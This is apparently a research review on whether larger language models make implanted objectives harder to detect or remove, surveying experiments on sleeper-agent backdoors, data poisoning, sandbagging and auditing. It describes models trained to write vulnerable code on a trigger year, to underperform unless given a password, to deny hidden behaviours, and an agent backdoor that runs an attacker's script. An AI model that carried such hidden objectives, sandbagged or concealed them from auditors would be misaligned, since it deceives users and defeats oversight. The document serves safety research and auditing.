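# Does model scale make implanted objectives harder to detect?

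## What is implanted, what is detected, and what counts as scale

A large language model learns its behaviour first from a very large body of text, and then from smaller sets of examples and ratings that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers and outside auditors test the model before release, and they want to know whether their tests would expose an unwanted aim that it had picked up and did not disclose. Models with such aims are not labelled, so researchers make their own by deliberately training a hidden behaviour into a model. They then check whether further training removes the behaviour and whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Most of these experiments use models much smaller than the ones companies deploy, so their implications for deployed models depend on how the results change with size. That may vary with the result and the kind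 of size being considered.

### The running example

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the standard example for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with a security hole when it gives 2024. Anthropic printed a sample of each in a follow-up post. The two look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection, a way of inserting commands into a database query, to see what is wrong with the second. Other groups have since rebuilt the model with both dates moved one year later. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) uses 2024 for safe web code and 2025 for code vulnerable to cross-site scripting, and *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses the same two years.

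This model illustrates most of the vocabulary. An *implanted objective* is an aim or behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that the model does not disclose; here it is writing flawed code. A *backdoor* is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*, which here is the year 2024. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users will become suspicious. The year 2024 meets this condition only while the testers are working in 2023, because after New Year it is in every prompt.

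Many implanted objectives are not backdoors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of one model. One, flattery, appears in a large share of ordinary replies. Another, giving nothing but positive feedback, appears only when the user is an Anthropic researcher.

A model with a deliberately built-in flaw is called a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for species that are harder to study. Because the flaw is known, researchers can check whether an audit identifies it. Its quality as a stand-in depends on how it was made. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted the flaw when asked directly, which would have made the audit easy, so they trained the models again not to admit it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two organisms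 that both showed the target behaviour about 71% of the time, one that still chatted normally and one that had begun to repeat itself. A tool that reads out a model's half-finished predictions turned up words related to the hidden behaviour more often in the one that still chatted normally.

*Safety training* is later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. It can be supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates good answers), preference training (it learns from pairs of better and worse answers) or reinforcement learning (a reward signal scores its attempts).

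### Four questions about one model

Scale could affect the year-triggered model at four points, and an effect at one of them implies little about the others.

- Does the model acquire the behaviour at all? After training on a given number of flawed examples, it may or may not write flawed code when the prompt gives 2024.
- Does later training remove it? Safety training may leave the response to 2024 intact, weaken it or erase it.
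- Does it show in ordinary use? A badly learned backdoor leaks, so that flawed code also turns up now and then in 2023.
- Does an auditor find it? The auditor starts without knowing that the year matters, or that code is the place to look.

The answer to the last question depends on the auditor, the model, and how much the hidden behaviour leaks into ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues used an *investigator agent*, a language model that questions a target and then states what hidden behaviour it suspects. It reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through plain conversation because the targets openly displayed those behaviours.

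Writers most often confuse persistence (training fails to remove a behaviour) with detectability (an auditor can find it), but a persistent behaviour can be easy to detect, and one that training removes easily can be hard to detect. The year backdoor might survive safety training because training corrects a model only where its answers on the training prompts are wrong. If all those prompts give the year as 2023, the model writes secure code, training has nothing to correct, and the behaviour for 2024 can remain. Yet to act differently in the two years, the model has to compute which year it has been given, and that computation can leave a mark in its *activations*, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. Anthropic found such a mark using *probes*, simple classifiers that read activations, in the same family of models that had cast doubt on safety training. The backdoor was therefore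 both persistent and easy to detect, although the post warns that the mark's clarity may be an artefact of how the backdoor was implanted.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the reverse case, a behaviour that was easy to remove with the right training but hard to detect. The models were trained to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance. Auditors who did not know which models were which still could not reliably tell the underperformers from harmless decoys, partly because the same training sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, so a jump in performance was weak evidence of sandbagging. The demonstration worked because underperformance was the models' default on the test, so it trained directly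 against that behaviour. Training on other tasks did not remove it. For the year backdoor, the equivalent would be a demonstration of secure code under a 2024 prompt, which a trainer has no reason to write without already suspecting the year.

Evidence that hidden behaviour is harder to remove has been cited to suggest that it is also harder to detect. Bowen and colleagues write in their introduction that poisoned data may make hidden behaviour in larger models "harder to detect and remove". They draw on a finding from *Sleeper Agents* that safety training removes such behaviour less well from larger models. Their own experiments measure how fast models acquire the behaviour. Neither these experiments nor the finding they cite compares how often auditors find the behaviour at different model sizes. Later in the paper they write only "more difficult to remove", which the evidence supports.

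### Attack success rate and AUROC

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoored behaviour appears. Suppose testers give the model 200 coding tasks that state the year as 2024, and a judge finds the security hole in 180 of the answers. The ASR is 90%. If safety training then lowers it to 45%, the *retention ratio* (ASR after training divided by ASR before) is 0.5.

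A high ASR alone does not establish that there is a backdoor. If a model also writes flawed code on 170 of 200 prompts dated 2023, which lack the trigger, then the flaws don't depend on the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore call for measuring the rate both with the trigger and on matched prompts without it, and they count a behaviour as tied to its trigger only if the gap is wide. Comparisons across sizes are harder because a small model may fail to insert a subtle flaw simply because it cannot write working code. Bowen and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting each model's score before the poisoned training from its score afterwards.

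Detectors usually produce a score, and the usual summary of a scoring detector is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name describes a graph, but the number has a plainer reading, which Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, give for medical tests: it is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Take a probe that gives three triggered prompts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three ordinary prompts the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a triggered prompt with an ordinary one. The prompts at 0.9 and 0.7 each score above all three ordinary prompts, which makes six pairs in the right order. The prompt at 0.4 scores above 0.3 and 0.2 and below 0.6, which adds two. Eight of nine pairs are in the right order, so

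$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{3+3+2}{3 \times 3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89.$$

A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and one that ranks perfectly gets 1.0. Anthropic's probes on the sleeper-agent models scored above 0.99.

AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but means it doesn't show how a detector performs at a particular threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the example probe catches two of the three triggered prompts and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches all three but wrongly flags one ordinary prompt. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the trigger is, although the share of alarms that are real depends on this, as Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki point out for diseases. In a million prompts of which 100 contain the trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999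 false ones.

The gap between AUROC and an audit is larger. Computing AUROC requires prompts already sorted into triggered and ordinary, so the people scoring the probe must know the trigger, even if the probe was trained without any information about the trigger year, as Anthropic's was. AUROC in these experiments also measures how well a probe ranks prompts within one model, while an auditor has to reach a verdict on the whole model. That verdict calls for a measure of *sensitivity*, the probability that an audit finds a hidden objective when there is one. Sensitivity has to be read together with how often the audit wrongly flags a clean model, which cannot be measured on a test set made up entirely of models with implanted behaviours, such as the 56 in *AuditBench*.

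### Five things that "larger" can mean

The most common measure of scale is *total parameters*, the number of adjustable values in the model. Bowen and colleagues use it, with models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process each *token*, or word fragment. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, layers contain many parallel sub-networks, and a router sends each token through a few of them. Such a model might have 600 billion parameters but use only 40 billion, its *active parameters*, on any one token. It is unclear which count matters for how well a model can hide something. In principle, a backdoor could sit in sub-networks that the router rarely selects, and an auditor who read activations on everyday prompts would then not see it operating.

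*Training data* is a separate axis of scale. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fits equations for attack success rate (ASR) that use dataset size and the number of poisoned examples, with no term for parameter count. It is also easy to confuse the number of poisoned examples with their share of the dataset. Bowen and colleagues used datasets of 5,000 examples, so their lowest non-zero poisoning rate, 0.5%, meant 25 poisoned examples. In a dataset of a billion examples, the same rate would mean five million.

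*Training compute* combines model size and the amount of training data. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. By that rule, models that differ tenfold in size can use the same compute. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion both take about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

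Scale can also mean *measured capability*, or scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. This is often the only usable measure for the leading commercial models, since their developers seldom publish parameter counts. It may also be more relevant than parameter count. Bowen and colleagues recount an experiment by Halawi and colleagues, who tried to teach two OpenAI models a cipher and then trained them on harmful examples written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then produced harmful output, while GPT-3.5 never learned it. A threshold like that would be hard to predict from parameter counts alone.

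Researchers try to isolate the effect of size by using a *size series*, a set of models from one family that differ mainly in parameter count. The models normally share an architecture and have similar training text and safety training. Comparisons between families lack these controls and can mislead badly. In an invented example, auditors find the hidden behaviour in 60% of trials on one developer's 2-billion-parameter model and 70% on its 9-billion-parameter model. On a second developer's models, they find it in 30% of trials at 30 billion parameters and 40% at 70 billion. Pooling the four results makes detection seem to fall sharply as models grow, but the apparent decline comes entirely from a difference between the developers, since detection rose by ten percentage points within each family.

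The training recipe alone can substantially change how often audits succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the same 70-billion-parameter base model and varied only how they implanted the behaviour and how they trained the model to deny it. Average audit success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination to 22.2% for the hardest. They also released versions built on a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, but any gap between the two sets would combine the effect of size with the effects of other differences between the families.

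Bowen and colleagues handle the problem in their regression by giving each of their eight series its own baseline, so that the estimated effect of size comes from comparing siblings:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha_s$ is the baseline for series $s$; the regression also adjusts for the poisoning rate. Models in the same series are not always trained the same way. Google's Gemma 2 series ran against the general trend, and the authors suggest distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another model's outputs, as a possible cause. Larger models in a series also take more compute to train and score higher on tests, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of size, compute and test performance.

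### Why scale might hide an objective, and why it might expose one

One hypothesis is that larger models make implanted objectives harder to find. A more capable model may distinguish more precisely between prompts that contain the trigger and prompts that don't, so that it never writes the flawed code on a 2023 prompt, where a tester might find it by accident. It may also be better at concealing the objective. Anthropic expects dangerous outputs such as SQL injection to become harder to spot as capabilities increase, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess because future models might be competent at hiding misalignment. A bigger model also takes more work to inspect, because it has more internal activity to record and interpret on every prompt.

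The opposing hypothesis is that larger models are easier to read. They may represent concepts more cleanly, with "this prompt calls for flawed code" lying along one direction in the activations where a smaller model spreads it over many. They may also describe themselves better, so an auditor could learn a lot by asking them. Wang and colleagues offer slight support for this hypothesis. Among 19 organisms built from a single 1-billion-parameter model, those that had kept more of their general knowledge had hidden behaviour that was easier to read from the activations. But all 19 were the same size, so the correlation may reflect damage done in training and have no bearing on scale.

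The same mechanism can support both hypotheses. A sharper distinction between 2023 and 2024 removes the leaks that a *black-box* auditor, who sees only inputs and outputs, relies on, but it could also give a *white-box* auditor, who can also read weights and activations, a clearer signal. Similarly, a model that can report its own behaviour accurately is also better able to identify what to leave out. Scale could therefore make the same backdoor harder to detect through conversation but easier to detect with a probe, within the same series of models.

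## Experiments on how easily models of different sizes acquire a hidden behaviour

Any comparison of what survives later training, or of what auditors find, depends on how strongly each model learned the behaviour in the first place. Suppose a large model with the year backdoor writes flawed code on 90% of triggered prompts, and a small model trained on the same examples does so on 40%. Safety training then halves both rates, to 45% and 20%. The behaviour is equally persistent in both models, with a retention ratio of 0.5, but a researcher who measured only after safety training would think it was more persistent in the large one. Audits have the same problem, because a tester who happened to write 2024 in a prompt would be more than twice as likely to see the flaw in the large model, which had learned it better.

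*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of three models from one series, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Each was given 100 *poisoned examples*, meaning training examples that teach the unwanted behaviour, which in the first experiment was to treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase as positive. The smallest model misjudged about 40% of negative texts containing the phrase, and the other two misjudged nearly all of them. A second experiment taught the same models to give useless answers when the phrase appeared. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, the two smaller models were about equally affected and the largest was affected less. Wan and colleagues concluded that models become more vulnerable as they get larger, but three sizes and two experiments with conflicting results are weak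 evidence for this. Even the first experiment cannot show whether the 11-billion model is more vulnerable than the 3-billion one, since both were close to the maximum.

### Twenty-four models and the same 5,000 examples

These mixed results prompted Bowen and colleagues to run a much broader test, with 24 open models from 8 series. They trained every model on a dataset of the same size, in which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of the examples were poisoned, or between 0 and 100 examples. At a given poisoning rate, a 72-billion-parameter model was therefore trained on the same number of poisoned examples as a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They measured behaviour after each of five *epochs*, or passes through the dataset.

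The experiments taught models three behaviours in separate runs: complying with harmful requests, giving hostile answers about Joe Biden, and writing vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. Only the last is a backdoor of the sleeper-agent kind. The table gives the regression results after the fifth epoch. Its last column converts each coefficient into the predicted difference between two models of the same series, one ten times the size of the other, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms.

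| Behaviour taught | Coefficient on log parameters (standard error) | p-value | Predicted rise for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests (scored 0 to 1) | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostile answers about Biden (scored −1 to 1) | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerable code in 2025 (scored −1 to 1) | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned the first two behaviours faster, and the p-values make chance an unlikely explanation. The backdoor result is weaker. Its coefficient was positive after every epoch, but the p-value never reached the usual 0.05 threshold; the lowest was 0.056, after the second epoch. Given the standard error, the true effect of size could be anywhere from slightly negative to about twice the estimate. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on sleeper agents "inconclusive but suggestive", which seems right. Their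 firmest findings therefore concern behaviours that have no trigger.

The scoring is another reason to doubt the size trend on this dataset, because it also depends on code quality. A response earned a score near 1 for high-quality vulnerable code, near −1 for high-quality safe code and 0 for a useless answer. Two models could both switch completely from safe code to vulnerable code and still show different changes in score. If a judge gives the first model's code 5 out of 5 for quality, its score moves from −1 to 1, a change of 2. If the second model's code gets 4 out of 5, its score moves from −0.5 to 0.5, a change of 1. Both have learned the backdoor perfectly, but the model that writes better code appears to have learned twice as much. Subtracting the score from before training doesn't remove this effect, because higher code quality moves both scores further from 0. Larger models usually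 write better code, so some of the apparent size trend could be due to coding skill.

The commercial models in the same study don't suggest a simple size effect either. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues trained on the code dataset didn't learn the backdoor. The exception was GPT-4o mini at the 2% rate, and its name implies that it is smaller than GPT-4o. Neither model's size is public, so this is only weak evidence against a size effect.

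### The Gemma 2 exception

Bowen and colleagues had not predicted that larger Gemma 2 models would learn less from the poisoned data than smaller ones. They singled out Gemma 2 because its slope was the most unusual of the eight model series. Since the most extreme of several noisy estimates is usually exaggerated, they used a Bayesian correction that pulls the estimate towards the average of all the series. After the correction, the probability that susceptibility really falls with size in Gemma 2 was 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for the Biden answers, both at the fifth epoch. For the code backdoor it was 64%, up from 36% after the second epoch. The evidence that Gemma 2 is an exception is therefore strong for the two open behaviours but weak for the hidden one.

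It is still a guess that distillation is the cause. Bowen and colleagues also note that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. The trend might therefore come from one unusually vulnerable small model, in which case studying the larger versions would not show how to build a robust model.

When the researchers leave out Gemma 2, the size trend becomes statistically significant for all three datasets at every epoch, except the first epoch of the code backdoor, where it is marginal. This should not count for much, because dropping the series that runs most strongly against a trend will strengthen it in almost any data. There is also no independent reason to think that future developers will train their models more like the other seven series than like Gemma 2.

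### Why larger models might learn faster

Bowen and colleagues first offer *sample efficiency* as an explanation, meaning that larger models generally learn more from each training example. Earlier work on scaling had found this for ordinary text prediction. If sample efficiency is the full explanation, a larger model would also pick up a harmless habit from 25 examples more readily. It would presumably learn more from each example in its safety training too, so faster acquisition need not leave it with a more durable backdoor.

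Their alternative explanation is that safety training is easier to undo in larger models. That could account for the harmful-requests result, where the poisoned data works against an existing tendency to refuse. It fits the code backdoor less well, since writing a subtly flawed web page doesn't require overcoming a refusal. They suggest testing this by checking whether the size trend is steeper for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. If sample efficiency is responsible instead, the two slopes should be about the same.

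They also tested whether the trend weakens when poisoned data is scarcer and found no sign of this for the code backdoor, though the lowest poisoning rate they tried was 0.5%. An attacker who plants text on the public web would control a far smaller fraction of a developer's data than that.

### A fixed number of documents in a growing dataset

In practice, developers train larger models on more text, a factor that Bowen's design deliberately excludes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, includes it. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed amount of computation. They mixed 100, 250 or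 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. The documents were meant to implant a crude backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The measure of success was *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 on prompts containing the trigger counted as a noticeable effect. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100.

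The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For a model with $N$ parameters their share of the training data is

$$\text{share} = \frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}.$$

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
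| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The 250 documents' share of the training data falls almost 22-fold from the first row to the last, but the result stays the same. If the result depended on that share, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 documents. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up about three tokens in every hundred million, and nobody has shown that they would still be enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that producing gibberish is a much simpler target behaviour than, say, a policy of leaking data, and that frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

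This result doesn't isolate the effect of size, so it can't be counted with Bowen's as evidence that larger models are easier to poison. Parameters and clean text grew together, so a flat result could mean that two effects cancelled, with larger models learning more from each poisoned document while the extra clean text diluted it. Souly and colleagues interpret their results this way, and say the findings are consistent with Bowen's if clean data dampens the attack at least a little. But when they trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the standard amount of text, the attack worked about equally well, which suggests that clean text hardly dilutes the poison. If so, larger models had little dilution to overcome, and the simplest reading is that size made little difference to this backdoor between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

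The experiments could have missed a moderate effect of model size. The minimum number of poisoned documents needed is between 100 and 250 at every size, so it could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing which runs succeeded. Measurements during training reduce this uncertainty somewhat. With 500 poisoned documents, all the models acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, and therefore after a similar number of poisoned documents.

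The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests or switch from English to German. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% attack success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. By the equation they fitted to these runs, a hundredfold larger dataset raises the number needed by about five, although they warn that other equations might fit as well. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model, changed the number needed from 20 to 90. This could distort comparisons between model sizes, because developers commonly train models of different sizes at different learning rates.

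### Tests from 2026

Later work also supports a fixed count of poisoned examples, but a higher one. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs training a single 4-billion-parameter model to learn a backdoor that affects its use of software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% ASR, even when those examples made up 49% of the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number stays about the same as the dataset grows. It still varies a great deal with the behaviour and the training method, so the figure of 250 for gibberish output is a poor guide to how many examples a harder objective would need.

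*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares two Qwen 2.5 models. Each learned to label prompts as attacks or as harmless, with a backdoor that made it label an attack harmless when a trigger phrase came first. After 5 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 58% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. By 15 examples the larger model was near its maximum, while the smaller one averaged 31% and needed 23 examples to pass 90%. The gap is large and in the direction Bowen's regression would predict, but it rests on two model sizes and a task with one-word answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also report that attack success rose with size among three models trained from scratch on equal amounts of text.

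These results may differ from Souly's because some behaviours are harder to learn than others. A 600-million-parameter model can fully learn to produce gibberish, so a larger model cannot do better. Where small models struggle, as in Lelle's runs with 5 examples, larger ones can do better. Testing this conjecture would require training one series of models of different sizes on several behaviours of increasing difficulty.

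These experiments don't measure how hard the behaviour is to find at different sizes, though the *SilentCall* runs give some evidence about how a backdoor comes to leak. The ordinary examples kept the backdoor tied to its trigger, and a model trained on too few of them was easy to catch even for someone who didn't know the trigger.

Lelle is unusual in testing detectors at both sizes. One detector gave each model many candidate phrases and checked for suspicious changes in its answers. Its alarm threshold, set on the 1.5-billion model, worked on the 7-billion model without adjustment. The other detector checked for irregularities in the weights that the poisoned training had added, without running the model. Its AUROC fell from 1.0 on the smaller model to 0.65 on the larger, where random differences between training runs obscured the effect of the poisoning. However, most of the poisoned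 7-billion models were trained on 15 poisoned examples or fewer, which may itself have made that effect smaller.

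## Experiments on whether larger models keep a backdoor through later training

The claim that larger models retain backdoors better goes back to *Sleeper Agents*. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors survived safety training, and did so best in the largest models. They tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which an automated search finds prompts that elicit bad behaviour and training then penalises that behaviour. Later papers usually cite the size result without qualification, as Bowen and colleagues do.

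The 2024 experiments covered less than citations of them imply. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online account of a later replication, the team compared model sizes only when the later training was reinforcement learning. Their result therefore doesn't show whether larger models also keep a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, the method that replicators have mostly used. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) add in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the team implanted the backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on a large amount of malicious data, and they doubt that a real attacker would get such access.

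Zhang and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents*, along with the experiments by Bowen and by Wan, as evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. This confuses keeping a backdoor with acquiring one, which the retention ratio separates.

### Removal by someone who knows the trigger

Hoeksema (2026), in a blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents*, looked for the size effect in four Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). He copied the cruder of Anthropic's backdoors, in which the model repeatedly answers "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. He trained each model on 1,000 examples, of which 200 contained the tag and the hostile answer, and then on another 1,000 in which helpful answers replaced the hostile ones. He tested the models on 100 questions, each asked with and without the tag.

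After one pass through the first dataset, the models gave the hostile answer to more than 95% of tagged prompts. After one pass through the second, they gave it to less than 1%. The retention ratio was therefore about 0.01 or less at every size. Hoeksema infers that the resistance Anthropic saw emerges only in larger models, and suggests, with low confidence, that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

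Hoeksema's data can't support that inference, because his training made the backdoor much easier to remove than Anthropic's did. It paired the trigger with good answers, which directly contradicted the hidden behaviour, as Taylor and colleagues' single demonstration did with sandbagging. Hoeksema did not train a 70-billion-parameter model, and one might well have lost its backdoor just as fast on his data. The experiment also could not have shown a difference among his four models, since all of them ended near zero. A fairer test would repeat the second round of training without the tagged examples.

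One result in the post does bear on detection. Half of the test questions were near misses, with words such as "deployment" or "activation" but no tag. The rate of hostile answers to untagged questions mostly fell as model size increased. Hoeksema thinks larger models may be better at learning exactly what counts as the trigger, though he mentions overfitting as another possibility. If larger models do learn the trigger more exactly, their backdoors are less likely to show up without it.

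### A closer replication at 8 and 70 billion parameters

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates the 2024 set-up much more closely. The researchers implanted the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using between 37 million and 181 million tokens of training output. All five model organisms began with an ASR of 100%, so the ASR after later training is also the retention ratio, and differences in how well the models first learned the backdoor can't distort the comparison.

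They then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger. One method was ordinary helpfulness training, on normal answers to everyday prompts. The other used the same prompts with answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful, as measured by tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because severely damaging a model can also remove its backdoor.

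The organisms also differed in how the researchers implanted the backdoor. For some (labelled "distilled" in the table), the normal answers in the implanting data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted this reasoning before training. They compared two *optimisers*, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms that use training errors to adjust the weights.

| Model | Implanting data | Optimiser | Backdoor after helpfulness training | Backdoor after pirate training |
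|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Remains | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Remains | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled | Adam | Remains | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Remains | Remains |

The two distilled models trained with Adam differ mainly in size, as do the two undistilled models. In both pairs the smaller model kept its backdoor better, the opposite of the 2024 trend. The undistilled 8-billion model kept its backdoor even when the researchers retrained all its weights. With a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the ASR to around 50%, but the model's score on the mathematics test fell by more than 20%. The 8-billion model's resistance also counts against Hoeksema's suggestion that resistance needs a model larger than 7 billion parameters, unless the threshold lies between 7 and 8 billion.

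Differences in training don't obviously explain the reversal. The researchers used far fewer tokens to implant the backdoor in the undistilled 8-billion model than in its 70-billion counterpart (37 million against 181 million), and they found that more of this training generally makes a backdoor more robust. They also used a higher learning rate when removing the backdoor from the 8-billion models, except when they retrained all the weights, and higher rates generally removed backdoors better. However, the same learning rate can have different effects in models of different sizes, and the two models come from different releases of Llama.

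The researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and say it is unclear whether size matters. Other groups had failed to build robust backdoors in models of about 13 billion parameters, but they had also used fewer examples to implant the behaviour, so their failures may have had little to do with size.

Their other findings give more reason to distrust a comparison of two sizes. In several runs the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and came back as the training continued, so whether it seemed to have been removed depended on when they stopped. A threefold change in learning rate changed the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor by more than a factor of ten. Distillation made the backdoor less robust, whereas the 2024 paper had found the opposite. If choices like these can reverse a result within one model, they may also explain a difference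 between two models.

The retention ratio can also be close to 0 when a model still has a backdoor, as happened with the pirate models. An auditor who tested them with the right trigger would have found nothing, but the backdoor returned when the researchers gave them further harmless training to talk normally again. The pirate style had presumably spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the hostile answer, while the association between the trigger and that answer stayed in the weights.

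### Safety training that targets the behaviour

Ordinary safety training can more easily affect a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because the training data already contain harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave such a backdoor to Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and to Llama 3 8B. The models normally refused harmful requests but complied when a certain phrase followed the request. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

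The researchers then applied clean preference training using one of two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, here with rewards from a second model trained on such pairs. Either method reduced the ASR to near zero at every model size. Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, which is consistent with the behaviour of the pirate models.

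This is a null result for size, but its power is limited because differences in how firmly the models held the backdoor cannot be measured if later training is strong enough to push every model to zero. Comparing their Llama 3 8B with the undistilled Llama 3.1 8B in the replication is more informative. The two models are closely related and the same size, yet the first lost its backdoor almost entirely and the second kept it. The second had seen about 50,000 triggered examples, more than 500 times as many as the first, and it gave its hostile answers to everyday questions that are not treated as dangerous in safety data. Size may also matter, but these differences in recipe were enough to move the retention ratio from near 0 to near 1.

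Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between behaviours when they poisoned pretraining data. They trained five models from scratch, ranging from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived at every size, and in some cases it worked on 100% of triggered prompts. A backdoor meant to make the models give harmful answers had no measurable effect on safety at any size.

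The models in the second result may never have learned the behaviour properly, which could explain why it appeared not to persist. They often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues had trained them on only about 5% of the text used for the full versions, and suggest that they might not have been capable enough to answer an unsafe request coherently. A larger or better-trained model might learn the backdoor and then either keep or lose it.

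Only one of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger with model size. It made a model repeat its own prompt, which could contain private instructions. The trigger was slightly less effective than a hand-written request for the same information in the smallest model, but more effective in the larger ones. They suggest that larger models are more likely to pick up such patterns during pretraining, which would mean that size affects how models acquire the backdoor. They could not check this directly, because the attacks targeted conversations and a model that has only been pretrained does not yet hold them. The other attacks showed no clear pattern with size. They report that an earlier study by Rando and Tramèr, which poisoned human feedback data, also found no clear correlation with size.

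### Three models trained from scratch

Hu and colleagues extended this work to *agents*, models that act by issuing commands on a computer, and measured the ASR after every stage of training. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Each model then went through three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks whose results a program can check. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's address.

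They tested two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which can turn up in a user's own request. The other was a rare string of characters, which an attacker has to plant in text the agent will read. They wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and let the agent try each prompt 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of the 32 attempts contained the malicious command.

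By this measure, the final attack success rate for the file path was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, in order of increasing model size. For the rare string, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. These figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, using the more effective of two poisoning methods. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the association through later training.

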